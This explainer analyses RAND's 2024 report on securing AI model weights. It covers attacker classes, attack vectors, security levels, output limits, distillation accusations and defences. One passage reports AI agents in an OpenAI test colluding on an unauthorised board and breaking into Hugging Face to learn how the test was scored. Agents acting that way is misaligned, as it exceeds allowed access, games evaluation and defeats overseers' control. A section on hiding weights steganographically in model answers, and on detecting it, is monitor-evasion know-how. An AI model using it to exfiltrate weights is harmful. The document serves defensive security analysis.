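# "Securing AI Model Weights" (RAND, 2024): Claims and Reception

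## What does the report argue, and why does it single out model weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights* examines how the companies that build the most capable AI systems can stop others from stealing them. RAND, a non-profit public policy research organisation, published it in May 2024.

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers run enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its answers. Once training ends, the weights hold nearly all of the model's abilities. They are stored in a file, and someone who copies it can use the model without the developer's help or knowledge if they have computers to run it on and know how the developer laid out the network. Security specialists use the term "exfiltration" for copying data out of a protected system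 without permission.

A developer can monitor customers who use a closed model over the internet and cut them off for abuse, but it can't monitor a thief who has a private copy. The thief can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, until it stops refusing harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, likens stolen weights to weights released for anyone to download, except that a theft may come without any of the precautions a developer takes before a release. In a long interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author named biological weapons as the misuse that worried him most.

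Nevo directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies and produced the study. An interim version appeared in 2023. RAND released the final text in May 2024, announcing it in a 30 May newsletter, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024), and in June added acknowledgements, corrected the formatting and extended an appendix. Gifts from RAND supporters paid for the work. Five of the six authors, Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott, were at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, and so ran a business in the field where the study urges companies to spend more.

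### Why guard the weights

The report's case for protecting model weights starts with how much they cost to produce. A developer needs vast computing power, data and hard-won expertise to train a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and the resulting weights can be stored in a single file. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those are 2024 figures for training alone, and Nevo thinks the full cost is a good deal higher when talent and infrastructure are included.

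Using the file costs very little by comparison. "Securing AI Model Weights" puts the price of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At that rate, the $78 million spent on GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. (The report also converts the price to $0.0065 per word, which must be a mistake for $0.0065 per thousand words.) A thief also needs the architecture, the blueprint of the network, but may be able to work some of it out from the weights.

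The developer's safeguards then no longer restrict how the model is used. Monitoring runs on the developer's servers, so it does not cover a copy on someone else's. The developer trained refusals into the weights, and whoever holds the weights can train them out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also points out that many safeguards are in the weights themselves.

"Securing AI Model Weights" calls for early action because later models will plausibly be dangerous and defences against the best-equipped attackers take a long time to build. It suggests five years as an example. The argument does not require the models of 2024 to have been dangerous. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model before it starts building these defences would hold that model for years with inadequate protection, and nobody can recall a stolen copy.

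"Securing AI Model Weights" also questions whether companies should make these security decisions privately. A developer has commercial reasons to protect its investment, but if a stolen model helps someone attack the public, most of the loss falls on other people. Governments therefore need some way to ask whether a company's precautions would stop a given attacker. To give governments and companies a common vocabulary, the report defines five classes of attacker, lists 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting closer to the weights) and describes five levels of defence.

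The argument that model weights need protection because they are expensive to produce is weakest for the attackers that most concern the authors. A state that would spend up to $1 billion on a single operation can afford a $200 million training run. But it may lack the chips, engineers or time, and these are a better measure of what the weights are worth to it.

Another reason to focus on weights is that they are in some ways easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so security staff have some chance of noticing when someone moves them. Hardly anyone needs to read the whole file, because a server can answer users' questions without letting them copy it. An architecture is far smaller, so an engineer can memorize it, and many more employees need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. However, a developer cannot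 just keep the weights offline, because customers expect the model to be available at all hours.

### Scope and recommendations

The study covers theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It does not cover sabotage, such as secret changes to a model, misuse through a legitimate interface, what to do after a theft, or how governments might help prevent one.

"Securing AI Model Weights" says that whether a model deserves protection depends on what it can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar abilities elsewhere. It does not decide which models qualify, and it does not argue against open release. It notes that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once the developer has published it, and says the decision to publish should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access. The framework describes roughly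 what a company must do if it wants to keep a model from a certain kind of attacker.

On eight measures the authors are less reserved. They call them urgent for every frontier company, consider most of them feasible within about a year, and found that companies had not yet put them fully in place:

- Write a security plan that deals with the full range of ways to reach and steal the weights.
- Keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access.
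- Cut the number of people who have that access.
- Harden the interfaces to the model so that nobody can draw the weights out through them.
- Set up a programme against insider threats, meaning staff who steal the weights or help a thief.
- Build defence in depth, with several layers of protection in case one fails.
- Hire outside experts to attack the company's systems as a realistic thief would.
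- Adopt confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the rest of the machine even while in use. The authors rate this as the hardest of the eight, though with strong support in the industry.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and their chief executive is 98% sure that each one is honest. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', and the 98% is illustrative. Even at 99%, the chance of a leak would be close to 40%.

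These eight measures would not be enough against the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting a model from such attackers is "currently not feasible" while the model interacts with the internet. It wants companies to start early on the defences that will take longest to develop, including isolated networks and special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights. Nevo argues that improving security is still worthwhile, even though it can never be perfect, because each improvement reduces the number of organisations with the resources to steal a model's weights.

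### Stale models, open models and stolen ideas

Rodriguez asked Nevo how much a stolen model can be worth, given that it soon falls behind the next generation. Nevo replied that it depends on what the thief wants. He conceded that a model's age matters in a race between countries, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise have been. He thought age hardly mattered for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has moved on to a better one.

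The second half of that answer seems right for biological weapons, because a stolen model remains just as dangerous after its developer has a newer one. It is less clearly right for hacking, because defenders can use the newer model to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit with the stolen one. The "years of advantage" in the first half now looks like an overestimate, given the models that anyone can download for free.

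Several developers, many of them Chinese, publish their weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says these open-weight models became much more capable and popular within a year. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight models, a smaller lead than in January 2025. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers say China's embrace of open weights is closing its capability gap with the United States.

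Stealing an ageing model gains a thief little if he can download a comparable one within a year. This seriously weakens the case for guarding every set of weights for its whole life. It has much less effect on the case for guarding the newest weights, which no downloadable model yet matches. Similar scores on general tests also don't imply similar dangers. A developer who plans to publish a model can first filter hazardous material out of the training data. OpenAI, for instance, reported that its open gpt-oss models stayed below its high-capability thresholds even after it deliberately fine-tuned them for harm. A closed model whose developer relied on monitoring may have had no such treatment. RAND's own condition, whether people can get comparable abilities elsewhere, already allows for the objection that a thief could simply wait, though people will be able to get them elsewhere more often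 now than in 2024.

A different worry is that thieves may want a file other than the weights, or know-how that isn't stored in a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel that RAND published on 20 July 2026 and that Nevo and Bradley also co-wrote, applies the 2024 framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Such ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year.

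Drawing on 20 experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five security levels for ideas, parallel to the five for weights. Ideas are much harder to guard because a company can gather its weights on a few servers, while an idea exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. Even an important idea can be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Experts at RAND's workshop gave the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, on which modern language models are built. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people or systems hold the complete picture. At the upper levels this means isolated buildings, travel restrictions and, at the highest, possibly living quarters on site. The study leaves it to each company to judge which ideas, if any, merit such protection.

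Whether ideas are worth more than weights depends on the thief. Weights give him a working model immediately, without any research. An idea gives him nothing to run, but he can use it in every model he later trains, if he has the chips, data and engineers to train any. A terrorist group would want the weights, but a state with its own AI industry might prefer the ideas. That is a problem for the 2024 study, because its most expensive defences are meant to keep out exactly such states. Starting with weights is still defensible, mainly because they are easier to secure and a thief who gets them also learns some of the ideas used to make them.

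### Leaks and thefts so far

RAND knew of one clear instance, and possibly a second, of a leading model leaking irretrievably. The two are Meta's Llama, in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. Nevo gave the Llama case little weight because, he told Rodriguez and Harris, Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly anyway. As far as he knew, one person with access put it online. The case is therefore almost no evidence about whether a determined thief can beat a serious defence, but Nevo thought it taught people how easily others can strip out the guardrails that a developer adds by fine-tuning.

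The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented case of outright theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case seems to have come to light in 2026 either. In September, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The break-in is evidence about how hard it is to get in, but a thief would still have to find the weights, reach them and copy them out.

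eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies that same month of taking abilities from American models on a large scale. The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers without accessing its weights. RAND lists distillation among the 38 attack vectors, but securing the weights file would not have prevented it.

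It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of known thefts is. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Victims may not know they have been breached either. In the SolarWinds attack, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the intruders got in in 2019 and had about 14 months inside companies and US government departments before anyone noticed.

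## How did the authors judge which attackers could succeed?

With almost no confirmed thefts of model weights to study, the authors had to rely mainly on people who knew something about how such a theft might go. RAND (2024) lists interviews with 32 experts:

- 8 senior information security staff at frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
- 6 national security officials who specialise in information security
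- 6 prominent experts from the information security industry
- 4 independent AI experts who used to work at frontier AI organisations
- 2 specialists in insider threats

The authors also read academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and news coverage, mostly to back up their statements with real cases.

Of the 32 interviewees, 18 worked or had worked at a frontier AI developer. The experts thanked by name include Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer; Vijay Bolina, who held the same post at Google DeepMind; and Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser for cyber at the White House. So the companies and governments that RAND was advising also supplied part of its evidence. This was probably hard to avoid, since few outsiders know how a frontier company stores its weights. But company staff have an interest in which defences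 are considered necessary, and security specialists may be inclined to take threats seriously. The interviewers also asked each expert whom else to talk to, which tends to bring in people who already know one another. RAND says that not every expert supports every conclusion.

### Five classes of attacker

The authors first sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The budgets are upper limits for one operation.

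| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
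| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These are classes of operation, so one state can run operations in both OC4 and OC5. RAND thinks the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations ever reach OC5. It cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, which makes the OC4 figure plausible. The budgets are harder to interpret because an agency can reuse what it has already paid for. A flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or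 buy, but each further operation that uses it costs far less.

By definition, each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. OC3 fits this awkwardly because it includes both a criminal gang of ten and a single disgruntled researcher who has legitimate access and hardly any money. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment. That is sensible for planning a security budget, but it makes the OC3 scores harder to interpret.

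### The 38 attack vectors

The authors listed an attack vector if it met any one of three criteria: they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or several experts said that attackers had used it but the evidence was secret. Outsiders cannot check entries that rest on such testimony. RAND needed it for only a small number of advanced state attacks, and requiring public proof would have excluded the attacks that states hide best.

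The list has nine categories:

- **Running unauthorised code** (4 vectors): the attacker exploits a software flaw to make a machine carry out his commands, sometimes using a zero-day, a flaw that the maker and the security community don't yet know about.
- **Compromising existing credentials** (4): he guesses, finds or tricks someone into revealing a legitimate user's login, or widens the access he already has.
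- **Undermining the access control system** (4): he breaks the encryption or login software that decides who gets in, or weakens it in advance, as the CIA and German intelligence did by secretly owning the cipher company Crypto AG.
- **Bypassing the primary security system** (3): he finds a way around it, such as a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the data.
- **AI-specific attacks** (5): he exploits weaknesses in machine-learning software, or reconstructs a model from its answers.
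- **Nontrivial access to data or networks** (3): he listens in, picks up signals that equipment gives off, or gets into a network that has no internet connection.
- **Unauthorised physical access** (7): he reaches the machines in person, by anything from planting a small device to a military takeover.
- **Supply chain attacks** (3): he compromises a supplier whose equipment, code or staff the company trusts.
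- **Human intelligence** (5): he bribes, blackmails or plants someone inside, or gains influence over the organisation itself.

A real theft would usually combine several attack vectors. The count of 38 depends on how finely one divides them, and RAND gives it as "approximately 38" in its summary.

### What the scores mean

For each vector, the experts estimated how likely an operation in each class was to succeed. RAND then showed them its tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally brought experts together in workshops to argue about the results. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. These are eight of the 38 rows:

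| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digital access to networks with no internet connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
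| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Social engineering means manipulating people into giving away access or information. According to the table, even an amateur has about a 50% chance of succeeding at it, and a criminal gang has more than an 80% chance. Getting an agent hired is much harder. A gang has at most a 20% chance, an ordinary state operation 40–60%, and a top-priority one more than 80%.

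Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only widely available protections. If a vector targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score assumes that the defence is in place. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remain. A 5 therefore does not mean that a spy agency has an 80% chance of stealing the weights. For most vectors, attackers should have lower odds against a developer with better security than the average company.

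The estimate also includes whether the attacker would be willing to carry out the attack, given the cost and risk. That presumably explains why a military takeover scores only 2 for the world's most capable states, even though they surely have enough soldiers to seize a building.

### The cut-off at 1

RAND used the scores to help decide which defences belong at each of its five security levels. A defence against an attack vector first appears at the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. Placing a job candidate scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so this rule would introduce defences against it at level 4.

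A score of 1 can hide a serious risk. Suppose a criminal gang's real chance of success with some vector is 10% per attempt. The chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. Yet the vector still scores 1, and the rule would not require a defence against it at level 3. The vector would also score 1 if the real chance were 1% per attempt, although at least one of the 20 attempts would then succeed only about 18% of the time.

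RAND warns that many attempts raise the overall chance of success, but its rule doesn't include the expected number of attempts. The 88% figure is probably too high for repeated attacks on one company, because the score includes the chance that the weakness exists at all. If it doesn't exist, all 20 attempts fail. The authors also adjusted the levels in later rounds of consultation. Even so, a company that expects frequent attempts should not treat a score of 1 as a reason to ignore an attack vector.

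The cut-off does little to separate the two strongest classes of attacker. Counting the scores above 1 gives 10 feasible vectors for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest jump is from the lone professional (OC2) to the gang or insider (OC3), while the only vector OC5 adds to OC4's is a military takeover. OC5's attacks are more likely to work, with 20 vectors having a better than 80% chance of success, compared with 9 for OC4. Because the cut-off alone would add almost nothing at level 5, that level's much heavier demands must come mostly from the experts' broader judgement.

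### How reliable are the scores?

The scores look more precise than they are. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. The table doesn't show how many experts contributed to each score or how much they disagreed.

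The authors also disregarded an expert's claim that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack if documented cases showed that it had. That seems right, but it mostly corrects scores that are too low, because the lack of a known attack can't disprove a high score. RAND considers underestimation the greater danger, since capable states probably have methods that no one else knows about. The scores could therefore be somewhat too high for familiar attacks and too low for secret ones.

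Experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks and about OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the abilities of states. Opinions on model extraction, which means working out the weights from a model's answers, ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Its printed scores of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 may therefore describe a middle position that few of the experts held. Some evidence on extraction did exist, because researchers had already used ordinary customer access to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices.

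Disagreements about what states can do are hard to settle because officials who know of classified operations can't show the evidence, so other experts can't check their claims. The scores for OC4 and OC5 are therefore the least reliable in the table, yet the case for the most expensive defences depends on them.

Some of the report's counts are also inconsistent. The methods chapter gives 32 interviews, which matches its breakdown, but the conclusion gives 31. The text lists eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, while the table has nine. Eight would be correct for vectors feasible for both OC4 and OC5, which excludes the military takeover, and the conclusion does use "and" rather than "or". The summary's claim that "about a dozen" vectors are feasible for states but not for nonstate actors matches no count of the table at this cut-off.

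These slips don't change the conclusions, because RAND assigned defences by looking at each vector and never used the totals. The figure "about a dozen" overstates how many attacks only a state could carry out, but there are still eight or nine.

A less obvious but more important inconsistency is in whom the scores describe. The note under the table says that each score describes an "arbitrary" actor from the class, but the explanation says it describes the actor in that class who is best at the attack. These could be very different people in OC3, where a senior researcher with a grudge may find it easier than a typical gang would to reach a spare copy of the weights. If the explanation is right, a company that reads the OC3 column as the odds for a typical gang will overestimate that gang's chances.

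### Distillation since 2024

RAND marked seven attack vectors, including distillation, with an asterisk because the attacks could change very rapidly. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used technique. It becomes an attack when someone uses it on a competitor's model without permission.

A thief who copies the weights gets the identical model and can run it at once, but he has to break in. Someone who distils a model sends many questions to the same service any customer uses, then trains his own model on the answers. He needs his own chips and engineers, and the imitation may be good at the kinds of task he asked about and worse at others. RAND included distillation because the result might work much like the original.

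In September 2026, US agencies accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the alleged distillation went back to late 2024 and that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and counted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

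Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so limiting each account's use might not have stopped them.

These accusations raise the question of whether RAND's scores were too low. A company spying on a competitor belongs in OC3, where distillation scores 2, which means a 20–40% chance of success. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. That doesn't mean the government ran them, but even if the attackers belonged in OC4, the score would still be 2.

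If the agencies are right, a score of 2 now looks too low for collecting the answers, which six companies did over nearly two years. It is less clear that 2 was too low for reproducing the model. The agencies named companies they had caught, so we know little about how many others tried and failed, and having many answers doesn't guarantee an equally capable model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A new assessment would do better to score collection and reproduction separately.

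### When the attackers are AI agents

The five attacker classes are based on human staff and money, but AI has begun to do some of the staff's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still reprinted the classes unchanged in July 2026. Their analysis of expert discussions had one heading for attacks that use AI agents and another for AI systems that leak material because of misaligned behaviour, but neither is a separate entry among their 44 attack vectors.

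Three Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model. Judged by team size alone, they would fall between OC2 and OC3. They were security professionals and might have broken in without the model, so the case is only weak evidence that AI moves attackers up the scale.

An incident that July is much harder to classify. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described its investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

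Headcount is not much help in placing this operation on RAND's OC scale. No human team planned it, so counting only human staff puts it below OC1. If each agent counts as a person, the total of 700 is closer to the 1,000 people of OC5 than to the 100 of OC4. But the agents had none of a state's legal powers or decades of built-up access, and METR's account gives no reason to think that each one was as capable as an experienced professional. They don't fit RAND's idea of an insider either, although they were running on behalf of the company whose control they escaped.

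RAND's scale can still be used to describe an attack afterwards. Each class covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a team of a certain size, so one can ask what human team could have done the same thing. The scale is less useful for predicting who could carry out an attack, because skill, headcount and budget rise together in RAND's classes, and someone with a good AI model may now have the skill without a large team or budget.

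The scores for finding software flaws are probably the most out of date. RAND gave a lone professional a 2 for finding and exploiting an individual zero-day and a ten-person team a 4, and AI help could close much of that gap. The scores for bribery, wiretaps and physical break-ins have probably changed less, since those attacks still depend on people in the right place or on the powers of a state. A company using the table in late 2026 could reasonably give OC1 and OC2 the software scores of the next class up and keep most of the physical scores unchanged, but this is a guess until someone repeats the scoring.

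## What defences does the report propose for each class of attacker?

RAND matched each of its five classes of attacker with a security level. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs (OC1), and one at SL5 should stop the best-funded state operations (OC5). Each level has a benchmark, a list of example measures that RAND estimated to be the minimum for reaching it. Every level includes the measures from the levels below. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that there are 167 measures in total.

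"Securing AI Model Weights" presents its benchmarks as a calibration aid that security teams should adapt to their own systems, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A company could implement everything on the SL3 list and still have a gap that a criminal gang could use, or it could reach the same protection by other means. The lists are most useful for spotting a company that falls short almost everywhere. Extra effort in one area doesn't make up for neglect in another. For example, strong encryption on the main servers won't protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on a badly protected server.

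### The five levels

**SL1** consists of ordinary good security practice, much of which a company gets by using a large cloud provider. Staff need more than a password to log in, the IT team usually installs updates within two weeks, and the company encrypts the weights as best it can. The security team may be just one person. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established security products, because products they build themselves would probably introduce more flaws than they fixed.

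**SL2** is meant to stop a lone professional. It mostly consists of applying basic security measures everywhere. The company keeps weights only on servers, staff log in with physical security keys, and an outside firm tests the defences. SL2 does not cover insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at this level.

**SL3** is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, so outside a sealed room, even authorised researchers can access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. The company rescreens people with access every six months. It hires an elite outside team to try to break in, and gives that team employee logins and the source code. Its own security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger.

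**SL4** is meant to stop ordinary state operations, which may have many zero-days, so the company relies on hardware instead of software at critical points. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines, limits how much data the outgoing cables can carry, and routes every outside connection through simple chips that cannot run arbitrary code. According to the report, a standard cloud service probably could not meet these conditions. The security team has about 100 people and can veto product decisions.

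The report defines **SL5** more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. Training and much of the research would take place on a completely isolated network with armed guards, where nobody may work alone. To serve customers, the company would use a new device modelled on the hardware security module, a sealed unit that uses secret keys without revealing them. The device would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but could not release the weights.

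RAND specifies that this device's casing should meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic hardware. That must be an error, since the standard defines only four levels. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest. It also warns that meeting the standard may not be enough and recommends asking national security agencies for guidance, so a company that followed this advice would soon discover the mistake.

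### Fewer people with access

Nevo's 50-employee example gave a 36% chance that nobody leaks the weights. He told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people had access in 2024, even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. With 200 people, the same calculation gives a chance of less than 2%.

SL3 caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limits on the output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Nevo's formula gives a 13% chance that all 100 are honest, 36% for the 50 and 67% for the 20. A dishonest person in any group would still face other obstacles, so these figures are not the chances of avoiding a leak. Someone in the group of 100 could only get data out slowly, and someone in the group of 50 would have to smuggle a storage device past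 the guards.

Anyone who wants to copy the full weights also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. This greatly reduces the risk from dishonest insiders, because among 20 people who are each 98% likely to be honest, there is a 33% chance that at least one is dishonest but only a 6% chance that at least two are.

Like Nevo's example, these figures are based on the assumption that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. But one recruiter or shared grievance could turn several colleagues at once, so dishonest employees would tend to come in clusters. The chance that all 50 are honest would then be higher than Nevo's 36%, but a thief would also be more likely to have an accomplice.

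Some experts told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The report proposes restricting what people can do with their access, so that the number matters less. But popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of a model's inner workings, gives its users the full weights, so researchers at SL3 would have to replace it or work in the sealed room.

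### Limits on output

Researchers could also run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data it sends back. The limit applies to all output, because a thief could disguise weights as something else. Nevo argued that people can't take in more than about 100 bits per second anyway. To stay within the limit, the server could send the numbers behind a chart, and the researcher's computer could draw it.

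RAND gives several example limits. The table shows what each would mean for a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model if a thief used the whole allowance to send out weights without being noticed. The last column assumes that the thief needs only a tenth of the file.

| Limit | Output per year | Share of 1 TB | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: one server, 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 285 years | 29 years |
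| SL3: one researcher, 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 83 years | 8 years |
| SL3: 50 researchers, 1 GB a month each | 600 GB | 60% | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL4: all connections, 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 5% | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: isolated network, 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 60% | 20 months | 2 months |

"Securing AI Model Weights" suggests keeping total output at SL3 below 1% of the weights a year, but its quotas for researchers allow more. For a 1 TB model the limit is 10 GB. A single researcher's quota exceeds that, and 50 researchers could together take out 60 times the limit. The report argues that stealing a model this way would take too long to be useful, which is true for one researcher but not for an attacker who controls all 50 accounts. A company would do better to set the total first and then divide it, which would give each of 50 people about 17 MB a month.

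SL5's limit of 50 GB a month is also surprisingly high, although several people must review each transfer off the isolated network. That limit would fall within SL4's 5% cap only for a model of 12 TB or more.

A thief may need much less than the whole file. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but a model can still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the data. Many frontier models are also "mixtures of experts", made up of partly separate networks that handle different inputs. RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. Together, these reductions would shrink 1 TB to about 63 GB. RAND therefore advises companies to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller than the real one.

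Limits are hardest to apply to the servers that handle customers' requests. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT produced at least 12.5 GB (100 billion bits) a day. At that rate, a 1 TB model would use up SL4's yearly allowance in four days. A company could spread its customers over many installations, each with its own limit, but a thief who controlled enough installations could take a different piece of the weights from each.

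The experts debated output limits heatedly. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. On these figures, the limits seem to suit research servers but not a mass-market chatbot.

### Checking the answers for hidden weights

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the customer-facing case, in which an attacker has taken over a server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding a message in innocent-looking text. Simple filters can catch strange strings of numbers, but a skilled attacker can encode data in small choices between equally natural words.

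The defence detects whether an attacker has changed the wording of a language model's answer to carry data. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using a random-number generator. Anyone who knows the generator's starting number, or seed, can repeat the choice. A second, isolated server can therefore run the same model on the finished answer with the same seed and check whether it would have chosen the same tokens. Tokens the attacker changed don't match. Checking is typically three to ten times faster than writing because a model can process a finished text all at once.

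Even honest runs don't match perfectly, since tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how likely each token was to result from such differences, so that the checker could let plausible mismatches pass. An attacker who wants to stay undetected has to hide his data within those plausible mismatches.

They tested the method on open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, it cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. For a 1 TB model that sends out about 1 TB a day, stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

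But if the thief needs only a tenth of the file, 200 days becomes 20. The remaining leak of up to 5 GB a day would also use up SL4's yearly allowance in ten days. So the method gives a company time to discover an intruder, but it doesn't replace a hard limit. The paper also reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. For a service with millions of users, that difference could determine whether anyone can follow up the alarms. The method also cannot stop distillation, because distillation uses the model's genuine answers.

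### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before using them, and an intruder can steal them at that point. Confidential computing decrypts the weights inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read.

RAND says this protects the weights only if the protected area withstands physical attacks, creates the decryption key itself and never releases it, and runs only code that people have audited and signed in advance. That code must output nothing except the model's answers. Otherwise, an insider who could get his own code signed could have it print the weights.

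In 2024 Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that only one graphics processor, Nvidia's H100, supported the technique, that it wasn't really ready, and that Nvidia had not designed it to resist physical attacks. Like nearly all the experts RAND consulted, he was still enthusiastic about the technique, but he warned against treating it as a complete solution.

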